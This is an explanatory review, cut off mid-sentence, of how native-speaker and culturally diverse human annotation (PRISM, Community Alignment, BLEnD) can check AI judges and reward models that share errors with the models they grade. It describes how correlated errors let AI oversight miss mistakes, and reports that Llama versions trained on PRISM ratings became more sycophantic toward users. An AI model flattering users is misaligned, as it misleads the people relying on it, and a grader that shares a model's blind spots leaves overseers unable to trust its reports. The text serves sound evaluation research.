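# Native-speaker and culturally diverse human annotation as a check on AI evaluators

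## AI judges, shared errors and what makes a human check independent

Native-speaker annotation means asking people to rate, answer or correct text in a language they grew up with, often about a culture they live in. Researchers use it to build datasets for language models, and have begun to use it to check AI evaluators, which are language models that grade the output of other language models. Developers now use these evaluators for much of their grading, but most of the evidence that the grades are sound comes from English. If a model and its grader have both learned the same wrong thing about an Indonesian wedding, the grade won't reveal the mistake. Human judgments from many countries, as in the PRISM dataset, or questions and answers written by native speakers, as in BLEnD and Aya, might expose it. How useful they are depends on how many errors the models share and how researchers collect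 the human answers.

### How an AI judge works

An AI judge is a language model that scores, ranks or labels another model's output. Papers usually call this "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. The judge receives the user's prompt, the tested model's response, a rubric (a list of criteria) and sometimes a reference answer. It then writes a verdict, often with a reason.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric of six yes-or-no questions about whether a response refuses the request, is safe, is helpful, explains its decision, carries warnings, and takes account of the cultural cues in the prompt. This is pointwise scoring, in which the judge grades one response at a time. In pairwise scoring, the judge compares two responses to the same prompt. A typical pairwise prompt,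 which *TrustJudge* (2025) reproduces, instructs the judge to weigh helpfulness, accuracy and depth, to ignore length and order, and to finish with A, B or a tie. Without a reference answer, the judge can rely only on its training to decide whether a claim in the response is true.

A reward model does similar work while another model is being trained. Developers show annotators (people who rate, label, correct or write text for a dataset) pairs of responses and record which response in each pair they prefer. The reward model learns to predict those choices. It can then score any new response, and the developers adjust the main model until its responses score higher. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 such comparisons from over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions.

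Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so it can carry that model's biases as well as its annotators' preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom". The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 human preferences, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Offsetting most of the gap took roughly 100,000 preferences or more.

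The main arguments for using AI judges and reward models are cost and speed. People are slow, and a training run needs far more scores than any team could supply. There was also early evidence that AI judges were accurate. In 2023, the researchers who coined the term "LLM-as-a-judge" found that GPT-4 agreed with human judgments over 80% of the time in English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys how researchers have used the method in other languages. Of 650 papers on AI judges in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-technology research, only 33 used a judge to evaluate text in multilingual settings or in low-resource languages, which have little digital text and few datasets.

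The same survey lists the well-known faults of AI judges. They favour responses that appear in a particular position, are long, or resemble their own writing. A researcher can catch position bias by swapping the order of the responses. An error in the judge's own knowledge is much harder to catch, because rearranging the test does not reveal it.

### How a model and its judge come to share a skew

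A shared skew is an error or slant that the model under test and its AI judge have in common, so the judge misses it. The most obvious source is shared training text. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* that the makers of GPT, Llama, PaLM, Phi and Jamba all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a vast copy of the public web, and that several of these models also learned from Wikipedia and books. They trained pairs of models on datasets that partly overlapped, and varied the proportion of examples in common. The more data a pair shared, the more similar their internal representations became, in nearly every kind of model they tried. The experiment isolates overlap as a cause of similar representations, but the models were small, and models with similar representations do not necessarily make the same errors.

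That common text is also unevenly spread across languages. Models perform best in English because most training data comes from Western sources, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Where the web holds only a few pages in a language, developers probably all train on the same few. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test of 28 models on riddles from many communities, is consistent with this. Accuracy across models fell from 37.0% for languages with the most pages in Common Crawl to 12.7% for those with the fewest. In each of the eight hardest communities, between 15 and 25 of the 28 models scored below 10%. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 averaged only 43% and 39% there, about half their overall scores. Page counts are a rough guide, though, because speakers of Sudanese Arabic are among the hardest-hit communities even though Arabic as a whole has plenty of text.

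More errors can go undetected when a judge shares a model's misconceptions. Suppose a model errs in 20% of its responses, and its judge misses 20% of those errors, regardless of what caused them. Then 4% of all responses (0.20 × 0.20) are undetected errors. If the judge instead shares the model's misconception in three quarters of the cases where the model errs, the undetected share rises to 15% (0.20 × 0.75), even if the judge catches all the remaining errors. Assuming the judge never rejects a correct response, the measured error rate also falls from 16% to 5%, so the same model looks about three times as reliable under the worse judge. If the judge is a reward model, training then rewards the errors the judge misses.

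### How often different models make the same mistake

An obvious remedy is to use a judge from a different company, and much recent work has tested whether that helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, they overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than that one, because this method counted shared wrong answers as correct.

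Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same favouritism when nine AI judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. A large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Across all the judges, models more similar to the judge tended to get higher scores, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy.

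In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tests whether AI judges share errors because some questions have a tempting wrong answer that would mislead humans and machines alike. Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence relates to another (whether it follows from it, for example) on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. They were unanimous on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. When Kohli shuffled the errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation between two judges' errors dropped from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty explains only a small part of the correlation.

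A formula from survey statistics converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. Kohli's nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the formula to three newer models from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each picked the better of two responses 91–93% of the time. Their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The three judges are therefore equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges.

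Kohli estimates that human panels judging the same items are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice the figure for the models. This somewhat overstates how independent people are, because a judgment counts as wrong only when it departs from the human majority. The calculation also treats annotators as interchangeable, so it could not detect a bias shared by a group of them.

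Adding small open-weight models can make a panel of AI judges somewhat more independent without involving humans. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of these models hardly correlate with those of leading models (about 0.07), and that adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small judges are much less accurate, and the mixed panel's majority vote was correct 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a majority vote of just GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

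Unlike these tests, *Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) sets out to measure cultural knowledge. It uses a survey that had asked people in nine countries what matters most in their culture, sorts the answers into 11 categories such as cuisine and customs, and compares the result with how Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku described the same countries. The three models' departures from the human priorities correlated at about 0.97. That figure is probably inflated, because all three models' descriptions were spread rather evenly over the categories and the researchers subtracted the same human profile from each. Subtracting one uneven profile from three nearly flat ones gives three very similar remainders. The result does support the more modest finding that all three models flatten cultures in much the same way, and that switching between them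 would not help much.

### The conditions for an independent human check

Putting a person in the place of the second judge does not make the check independent by itself. Four things have to hold.

The annotator must know something that the model does not. For cultural and linguistic errors, this usually means a native speaker who also knows the place, since a fluent reader from elsewhere may know no more about a local custom than the model does. *Cultural Authenticity* shows how easy this requirement is to miss. A Gemini model sorted the survey answers, and the research team checked a sample of 258, using Google Translate and web search for languages that no one on the team spoke well. They found 97% of the labels correct, but for those languages they were in effect using one machine to check another.

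The annotator must also judge before seeing the AI judge's verdict. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment with 410 annotators, people who saw a model's suggested labels moved their own labels toward them. The model then scored much higher against those labels than against labels from people working unaided. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual annotation project, reveals the model's output only after the annotator has made an initial judgment. The human audit in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) hides the names of the models, the automatic scores and the automatic scorer's preference.

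The annotator also cannot use AI to produce the answer, because the human label may then simply be another model's output. Wang and colleagues let their annotators search the internet to check facts but prohibited tools based on language models, though such a rule is hard to enforce.

Finally, the annotator must be free to say that every option is wrong. Annotators usually choose among responses written by models. If all of the responses contain the same misconception, a forced choice records a preference for one version of the error. The pairwise prompt in *TrustJudge* has this problem because the only alternative to picking a response is a tie. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* gave its human annotators a fourth label, "Both bad / cannot judge". Wang and colleagues offered "Neither response is valid", but then removed every sample that even one annotator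 had given that label. This is sensible for training a reward model, but it discards the most interesting cases for finding shared skew.

### Agreement beyond chance

Once researchers have independent human reference labels, they need to measure how well an AI judge matches them. The simplest measure is the share of cases in which the judge and the human agree, but it can mislead badly when most cases get the same verdict.

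Take two raters who each accept 90% of responses and agree on 85% of them. That sounds good. But two raters who accepted 90% at random, without reading anything, would both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of responses and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, and so agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters actually fill:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

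If two raters each reject 20 of 200 responses and agree on only 5 of those rejections, they agree on 85% of the responses overall, but their Cohen's kappa is about 0.17. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Since a check is meant to find bad responses, kappa describes the raters' agreement far better than the percentage does. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement and can handle more than two raters.

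Vishnubhotla and colleagues found an extreme case when they translated responses about regulated fields such as finance from English into five other languages and tested whether a judge's verdicts stayed the same. Command-A's safety verdicts matched 98.67% of the time, yet alpha was 0.09. The judge rated nearly every response safe, and when it did rate one unsafe in one language, it seldom did so in another. Alpha's correction for chance agreement can also be too harsh. When almost every label is the same, a few disagreements can lower alpha sharply, so the researchers also report raw agreement.

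Neither number measures whether the raters are right. Two AI judges can reach a high kappa by making the same mistakes. A high kappa among human annotators also needs careful interpretation, because it depends on which labels the researchers kept. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.857 for their multilingual data, using a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Before calculating it, they kept only the three annotations per sample that agreed most closely, and dropped the samples on which even those three differed widely.

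## Surveys of what people prefer: PRISM and Community Alignment

Most large collections of human judgments about AI responses record preferences. A person reads a few responses and says which one they like best, or how much they like each. This requires no answer key, and reward models learn from this kind of data. Two collections reach well beyond the narrow groups of crowdworkers behind earlier datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Meta's Community Alignment, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), covers only five countries, but in five languages and with far more choices per person. Researchers can use both to see whose tastes an AI judge shares. Neither team set out to find errors, which matters a lot when using the data as a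 check.

### How PRISM collected its ratings

Kirk and colleagues recruited English speakers through an online work platform at the end of 2023. Each participant began with a survey about their background, their experience with language models and their values, and wrote a few sentences telling an imaginary AI how to behave. They then used sliders to rate how much various qualities mattered to them. Most agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important (averages between 86 and 89 out of 100). They were split on whether an AI should reflect their own values, which averaged 54, with answers spread widely on both sides.

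Each participant then held conversations with language models, usually six. Two could be about anything, two were about something tied to the participant's values, and two were about something on which people in their community disagree. The participant typed an opening message, and up to four of 21 models responded. The participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the rating as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores. The top-scoring model then continued the conversation, offering two responses at each turn. At the end, the participant rated specific qualities of that model and wrote a comment. The resulting dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses.

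The slider helps researchers find shared errors because a participant who thinks all four responses are bad can put all four near "Terrible", which a forced choice would hide. Researchers lose this information if they later turn the scores into better-and-worse pairs to train a reward model. A bigger drawback is that only one person rated each conversation. Without a second rater on the same responses, nobody can calculate a kappa among the humans or tell whether a low score reflects a local norm or a careless click.

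For PRISM, the researchers recruited about 300 people each in the UK and the US and matched them to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, though some skew remained. Elsewhere they ran 33 country studies with quotas, so that the countries with the most online workers would not dominate the sample. The whole sample still leans White, Western and educated. The conversations are almost entirely in English, so a participant in Chile could object to what a model said about Chile, but PRISM contains no evidence on whether the same model's Spanish sounds natural. The researchers also told the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, which left little room for the kind of detail where cultural mistakes tend to appear.

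### How the choice of raters changes the result

PRISM's first case study is about what people chose to discuss. Kirk and colleagues used software to sort the opening messages into 22 topics, then estimated how each topic's frequency varied with the participant's background. After controlling for the type of conversation, they found that 11% of these estimates were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary participants raised gender issues more than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and participants from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. A test set written in one country therefore reflects that country's concerns.

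Topics do not explain all the differences in ratings, though. People from different backgrounds often asked nearly the same thing. For example, one small cluster of messages asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven non-religious participants. Within such clusters, people still disagreed about which responses were good.

The second case study ranks the 21 models. The researchers imagined a walk from model to model, in which each step is more likely to lead to a model that raters often scored above the current one. If *P<sub>ij</sub>* is the probability of stepping from model *i* to model *j*, the models' scores π satisfy

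π<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> π<sub>i</sub> *P<sub>ij</sub>*

so a model's score is the share of time the walk spends on it in the long run. Beating a strong model counts for more than beating a weak one.

The ranking depended on who rated the models. Compared with the overall ranking, Llama-7b fell seven places among participants from Asia, Mistral-7b rose seven among those from Africa, and PaLM 2 fell four among Americans. The ranking also varied by topic. Zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversies and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Some of this movement is probably noise. When Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 people, the top ten models were nearly tied, so small differences in score could move a model many places. The regional shifts are good evidence that a ranking from one population may not hold in another, but weak evidence about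 what people in Africa or Asia want. The models are also long out of date, so the ranking is of little use today except to show how rankings can vary.

The third case study is the most relevant to choosing annotators. The researchers drew a group from the US or UK sample, used its ratings to pick one model, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Groups of 10 or 20 picked poor models more often than groups of 100. In the US, 100 men tended to choose a worse model for the population than 100 people drawn from the whole sample. Models picked by groups of 100 White participants suited the US population slightly better on average than those picked by mixed groups, but they suited people who were not White worse, which the average alone would not show.

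No choice of group could have satisfied everyone. The most popular model in the US sample won 45% of the opening sets it appeared in. That is well above the 25% expected if people chose among four models at random, but an AI judge that always picked this model would still disagree with more than half of the people who saw it. Disagreement between a judge and one PRISM participant is therefore weak evidence that the judge is wrong.

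### What 15,000 people and 21 models did with the same prompts

Community Alignment began with a survey that is separate from the dataset of the same name. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in samples that matched the adult population on age, gender, education and region. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with talking to one's mother, and each participant saw 20 of them. Professionals translated nearly all the material into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Half of the Indian participants read it in Hindi and half in English.

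Participants picked their favourite of four responses. One was the default response of Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers had selected the other three to differ in values, mostly along two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family, deference to authority) to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (such as tolerance and a say in public decisions). Two of the three responses were at opposite ends of a dimension and the third was balanced. Participants scored 1 for choosing the secular-rational or self-expression response, 0.5 for the balanced one and 0 for the one at the opposite end. Each person's average scores gave their position on the two dimensions.

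People within each country varied widely, but the five countries' distributions looked much alike, which is a problem for anyone who plans to use nationality as a stand-in for culture. Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions do separate countries in surveys about God or abortion, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that everyday requests don't bring out those differences. PRISM steered people towards values and controversies, which probably reveal more about a country than requests for packing lists do, so the two studies may not conflict.

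The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and placed the responses on the same two dimensions. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. The researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

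The 41% leaves out every occasion on which someone picked Llama's default response, which people did 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The researchers excluded these picks because the default usually leaned secular-rational or self-expressive, which gave that side two of the four options. When they put the picks back in, the scores moved towards self-expression, although many people in every country still leaned the other way. The models' usual style is thus more popular than 41% suggests, especially among Americans, and the figure does not mean that 59% of people dislike what the models write.

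The result also depends on GPT-4o's judgments, because there were too many model responses for people to read. GPT-4o compared each one with the balanced response and decided which was more secular-rational or more self-expressive. It agreed with the researchers' labels on 80–84% of test pairs for the first dimension and 88–91% for the second, with little difference between languages. But the test pairs were short responses, written to differ and then translated from English. In the study itself, GPT-4o compared a model's full-length response, composed directly in Hindi or French, with a balanced one of two or three sentences. It may be less accurate at that, particularly if longer responses mention more of the themes it looks for. Labels from native speakers on a few hundred of the models' own responses would have tested this.

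### Why similar candidate responses hide disagreement

Annotators can choose only among the model responses that researchers show them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone telling a chatbot about a loss. Some people would want a response that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model produces four secular responses, a religious annotator still has to pick one, and the data then shows a religious person preferring secular comfort.

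Developers usually generate candidate responses by running a model several times with some randomness in its word choice, controlled by a setting called temperature. For each model, the researchers measured how often a set of four responses contained at least one expressing a given value. On average, only 15% of the sets had a response expressing traditional values, and 30% had one expressing survival values. Raising the temperature did not reliably widen the range of values, because differently worded responses can express the same ones.

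Collecting more responses is a poor remedy. Suppose each response independently has a 4% chance of expressing traditional values. The probability that a set of four contains at least one such response is then 1 − 0.96<sup>4</sup>, or about 15%. To raise that to 60%, the annotator would have to read 23 responses.

Zhang and colleagues instead use negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of response in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. They do this simply by prompting the model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values". Although the prompt names no particular values, the share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose from 30% to 53%.

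The researchers next tested whether this changes what a model can learn. Using PRISM's opening prompts, they compared three sets of candidate responses: independent ones from a single Llama model, the original ones from PRISM's 21 models, and negatively correlated ones from a single Llama model. GPT-4o simulated an annotator who always favours a particular value, and the researchers trained new models on its choices. When the target was traditional values, one of the smaller trained models beat its untrained version 49% of the time with the independent responses, 56% with PRISM's and 81% with the negatively correlated ones. For survival values, the figures were 51%, 62% and 81%. Responses from 21 models were only slightly more useful than independent responses from one, which fits the earlier evidence that models from different companies share many errors.

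GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and scored the trained models. That is fair for comparing the three sets of candidates, since its mistakes affect all of them, but the experiment is little evidence of how well the trained models would suit religious people. More importantly for a check on AI evaluators, the method can't supply knowledge that a model lacks. It works because models can already write traditional responses but seldom do by default. A model that has the order of a wedding ceremony wrong will probably repeat the mistake in all four responses, even if they express different values.

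For the Community Alignment dataset, Meta used the new method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries during 2025. Some of the prompts came from the researchers and others from the annotators. In four of the countries, the annotators were native speakers of the national language, while those in India worked in Hindi or English, whichever they knew better.

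| | PRISM | Community Alignment survey | Community Alignment dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 15,000 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75, by birth | 5 | 5 |
| Language | Almost all English | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | Same five; 66% of comparisons not in English |
| Task | Rate each response on a slider | Pick one of four | Pick one of four |
| Candidate responses | Independent, from 21 models | Three selected for their values, one default | Negatively correlated, plus one default in the first turn |
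| People per prompt | 1 | About 1,000 per country | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The overlap between annotators in Community Alignment fills the largest gap in PRISM. When ten or more people rate the same prompt, a researcher can see whether an AI judge has departed from a near-consensus or taken one side of an even split. The language coverage is less complete than it looks, because the instructions were in English and Meta's contractor screened out people without some command of it. The dataset therefore lacks Hindi speakers who know no English, whose judgments would probably differ most from those of a model trained largely on English.

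### AI judges and reward models against PRISM's raters

Several teams have since used PRISM to test automated evaluators. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used slider scores from people in seven countries to form pairs of responses, then checked how often two public reward models gave the higher score to the response that the person had rated higher. Guessing would be right half the time. An older reward model from the OpenAssistant project averaged 58.6%, and the newer Tülu 3 averaged 62.6%, ranging from 51.6% in Mexico to 68.8% in Canada.

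The evidence that a reward model does no better than chance for Mexicans is thin. The researchers tested on 15% of the participants in each country and included any country with more than 20 participants, so a national score can rest on three or four people. Many pairs of responses are also hard to choose between, because after the opening turn both responses came from the same model. The scores don't follow a simple divide between rich Western countries and the rest, either. The OpenAssistant model did better on South Africa (64.1%) than on New Zealand (56.6%).

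Oh and colleagues then train reward models for individual countries. When a person's choice contradicts the public reward model, it is hard to tell whether the cause is a real cultural difference or a careless rating. The researchers assume that stronger contradictions are more likely to be noise or extreme views, so they give those choices less weight in training. This is reasonable for building a balanced reward model, but a person looking for a shared skew should read the strongest contradictions first.

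Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven public reward models with groups of people. Elle converts each model's scores for the possible answers to a question into percentages, then compares these with the percentages of people who favoured each answer. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, agreement with PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, and depended more on the reward model than on the demographic group. This range is hard to interpret, because a model whose scores barely differ will produce nearly even percentages, which can match a divided public by chance. The order of the groups, from best matched to worst, is more informative. On a second dataset, drawn from American opinion polls, this order was largely similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, so switching to another reward model would often leave the same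 groups matched worst.

Which groups an evaluator is closest to seems to depend on the type of evaluator. Elle's reward models came closest to people in the American South with less formal education. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared AI judges with annotators of known race, age and education. It reports that judges not told to adopt a particular identity were instead closest to college-educated annotators, and that most were closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones. The racial gap was about half as large in models with further training to follow instructions as in models without it.

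The most direct comparison comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which invited PRISM's original raters back in September 2025 to try four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. 530 people from 52 countries took part. The researchers then gave GPT-4o each person's 2023 profile, including their values and their instructions to an imaginary AI, and had it rank the four models as that person would. GPT-4o read the person's actual conversations in one version of the test and held its own conversations with the models in the other before ranking them.

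| | Picks the person's favourite model | Rank correlation with the person's order |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o, reading the person's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |

The last row compares the order a person gave with the order implied by their scores for the same four conversations. This is a realistic ceiling, but a low one, because the two disagreed about the person's favourite almost a third of the time. GPT-4o was still much closer to guessing than to that ceiling. Yet when Kirk and colleagues pooled everyone's rankings, the model strengths estimated from GPT-4o's rankings and from the human rankings had a correlation of 0.98 or more. A high correlation is easy to get with only four models, and one version of the simulation swapped the top two. Still, the results show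 a risk in validating an AI judge on averages, because it can put models in roughly the right order while misjudging most of the individuals it stands in for.

Part of the failure was ordinary position bias. After holding its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first model in its list best 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2%, whereas people showed only a slight preference for the last position. GPT-4o's choice of topics would be harder to correct. Human participants brought up abortion, immigration to the UK and recent news, while GPT-4o, simulating the same people, drifted towards safe, perennial subjects such as remote work. An evaluation that lets an AI write the prompts as well as grade the responses may miss the subjects on which people differ most. GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues expect better simulation methods to narrow the gap.

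### Preferences and errors

A person may prefer a response because it is true, or because it is warm, long or flattering. In the original PRISM data, Kirk and colleagues found that longer responses, numbered lists and a closing question raised scores, while refusals and reminders that the speaker is an AI lowered them. Together, these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. Length still had a clear effect in PRISM-X, where each additional 100 characters in an opening response multiplied its odds of being the favourite by 1.57.

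In PRISM-X, returning participants preferred versions of Llama trained on PRISM ratings to the ordinary version. The trained versions were also more sycophantic, meaning that they flattered users and avoided disagreeing with them, and participants favoured this even after the researchers controlled for length. The sycophancy scores came from another AI judge, GPT-5.4. The researchers ran it repeatedly, which showed that its scores were consistent but not that they were accurate.

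GPT-4o's simulated users rewarded length and sycophancy about as much as the real people did, which is the more troubling result for using people to check AI evaluators. When people and an AI judge share a weakness, comparing their preferences will not expose it, however many countries the people come from. Preferences also will not expose a factual error that sounds plausible to someone who has never had reason to check it. A Brazilian annotator can recognise a false claim about a Brazilian festival, but choosing another response doesn't record that this was the reason.

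Community Alignment's annotators wrote a short explanation of their choice for 44% of the comparisons, which could help a researcher separate complaints about facts from matters of taste. Meta required the explanations in English so that its contractor could audit them, which makes it harder to explain what is wrong with a Hindi phrase. An earlier pilot by Zhang and colleagues, with about 200 people in each of the five countries, went further by letting participants describe a better response if they liked none of those shown. For four more prompts, participants saw no responses and wrote the one they wanted.

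## Questions, answers and instructions written by native speakers: BLEnD and Aya

Native speakers can write questions with answers, or instructions with good responses, before a model responds, rather than choose among its responses afterward. BLEnD uses questions with short answers, which give researchers an answer key for scoring a model without an AI judge. The Aya project collected instructions and responses in many more languages, mainly as training material, and its test prompts are too open-ended for an answer key.

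### How BLEnD turns a question into a score

*BLEnD* covers everyday habits that locals know about but few people describe online, such as what people eat on their birthdays or which sports they play at school. Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) first asked at least two native speakers from each of 16 countries and regions to write 10 to 15 questions on each of six topics: food, sport, family, education, holidays and leisure, and work. They told the writers to avoid encyclopedic facts, yes-or-no questions and stereotypes. The researchers then removed duplicates and any question that made sense in only one country, which left 500 templates such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?"

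BLEnD replaced "your country" in its questions with each country's name, and native speakers translated the questions. It has 500 questions in English for each of 16 places, and the same 500 in the local language for the 14 places other than the US and the UK. The total is 15,000 short-answer questions in 13 languages.

Five people from each place then answered every question in their own language. Each gave one to three short answers, and the guidelines barred them from using chatbots or search engines. When someone chose "I don't know", the researchers discarded the response and asked another person. They stopped when they had five valid responses or when more than five people had chosen "I don't know". One or two local reviewers then removed answers from people who had misread the question, merged variants such as "go to bed" and "sleep", and translated everything into English. The final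 answer key lists each accepted answer with its number of votes.

One of the 500 questions asks what street food people like to eat. These are some of the leading answers:

| Place | Leading answers, with votes |
|---|---|
| United States | hot dogs (4), hamburger (1), tacos (1) |
| Mexico | tacos (5), quesadillas (3), tamales (2) |
| South Korea | stir-fried rice cakes (4), bungeoppang (1) |
| North Korea | tofu rice (4), synthetic meat rice (2), gimbap (1) |
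| Azerbaijan | doner kebab (5) |
| Algeria | couscous (4), chakhchoukha (2) |
| Ethiopia | chips (4), qollo (2) |

To score a model, the researchers ask it each question twice, once directly and once with an instruction to answer as a local person explaining the culture to a foreigner. A program reduces the words to their basic forms, strips accents where necessary and looks for the accepted answers. A reply scores 1 if it contains any of them and 0 if it contains none. The score for a country is then

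score = 100 × (number of replies that score 1) / (number of questions)

averaged over the two ways of asking. Questions that three or more annotators could not answer do not count. Three Ethiopians said they didn't know their country's most popular indoor sport, for example, so no model gains or loses by that question.

This score does not weight answers by their votes. A model that names tacos as American street food gets full credit because one of five annotators gave that answer, the same credit it would get for naming hot dogs.

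The Algerian answers look odd because the Arabic question asks which popular or traditional dishes Algerians like, without mentioning street food. The English version has the same problem because it uses translations of those answers. A model that names couscous as Algerian street food is marked correct, while one that names a snack Algerians buy from a stall may not be. One mistranslated question out of 500 hardly matters, but only someone who reads both languages would notice it, and nobody knows how many others there are.

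Myung and colleagues also built 37,557 multiple-choice questions, all in English. The correct option is the answer with the most votes, and the wrong ones come from other countries' answers. A question about South Korean street food might offer rice cakes alongside tofu rice, tacos and doner kebab. GPT-4 removed wrong options that meant the same as a correct answer, and generated more when there were too few. The short-answer key is therefore a more purely human check than the multiple-choice one.

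### How the models of 2024 scored

Across all the models tested, average scores in the local language ranged from 79.22% for the United States to 12.18% for Ethiopia. Spain scored 69.08%, Iran 50.78%, North Korea 41.92% and Northern Nigeria 21.18%. GPT-4, the best model overall, scored 80.95% on South Korea and 49.32% on North Korea. Both sets of questions were in Korean, so GPT-4's proficiency in the language explains little of the almost 32-point difference. These models are long out of date, and their scores are now useful mainly for what they show about the method.

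Myung and colleagues found that models did better in the local language when it was a widely used one like Spanish, and better in English when it was a low-resource language. That was true on average, but the two strongest models did not follow the pattern consistently:

| Place and local language | GPT-4, local | GPT-4, English | Claude 3 Opus, local | Claude 3 Opus, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
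| Ethiopia, Amharic | 25.9% | 46.0% | 35.4% | 40.8% |
| Northern Nigeria, Hausa | 45.9% | 37.7% | 46.4% | 35.0% |
| Assam, Assamese | 49.1% | 54.1% | 52.4% | 48.7% |
| West Java, Sundanese | 55.8% | 55.7% | 56.6% | 50.8% |
| Azerbaijan, Azerbaijani | 62.1% | 64.6% | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| Spain, Spanish | 79.0% | 67.9% | 78.8% | 61.3% |

Claude 3 Opus did better in the local language than in English everywhere in this table except Ethiopia. The average seems to have come largely from weaker models that could barely write Hausa or Assamese. The comparison also isn't quite fair to English, because an English reply has to match somebody's translation of a local dish or custom, and many of these can be translated several ways.

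The size of the answer key also affects the scores. American annotators gave an average of 4.38 different answers per question and Ethiopian annotators 2.55, so a model has more ways to be right about the United States. This probably explains only a little of the difference between countries. GPT-4 scored 81% on the South Korean key, which is nearly as short as the Ethiopian one (2.83 answers), but only 49% on the Assamese key, which is the longest of all (4.65).

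### What native speakers made of the rejected answers

A model's answer can be correct without matching the answer key. To check how often this happened, native speakers reviewed 120 GPT-4 answers per place that the program had rejected. They gave 1 point to an answer that was true of people there in general, half a point to one true in some circumstances, and nothing if any part was plainly wrong. The rejected answers earned 82.5% of the possible points for the UK and 27.9% for Ethiopia.

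These figures allow a rough correction. If the reviewed answers are typical of all the rejected ones, then

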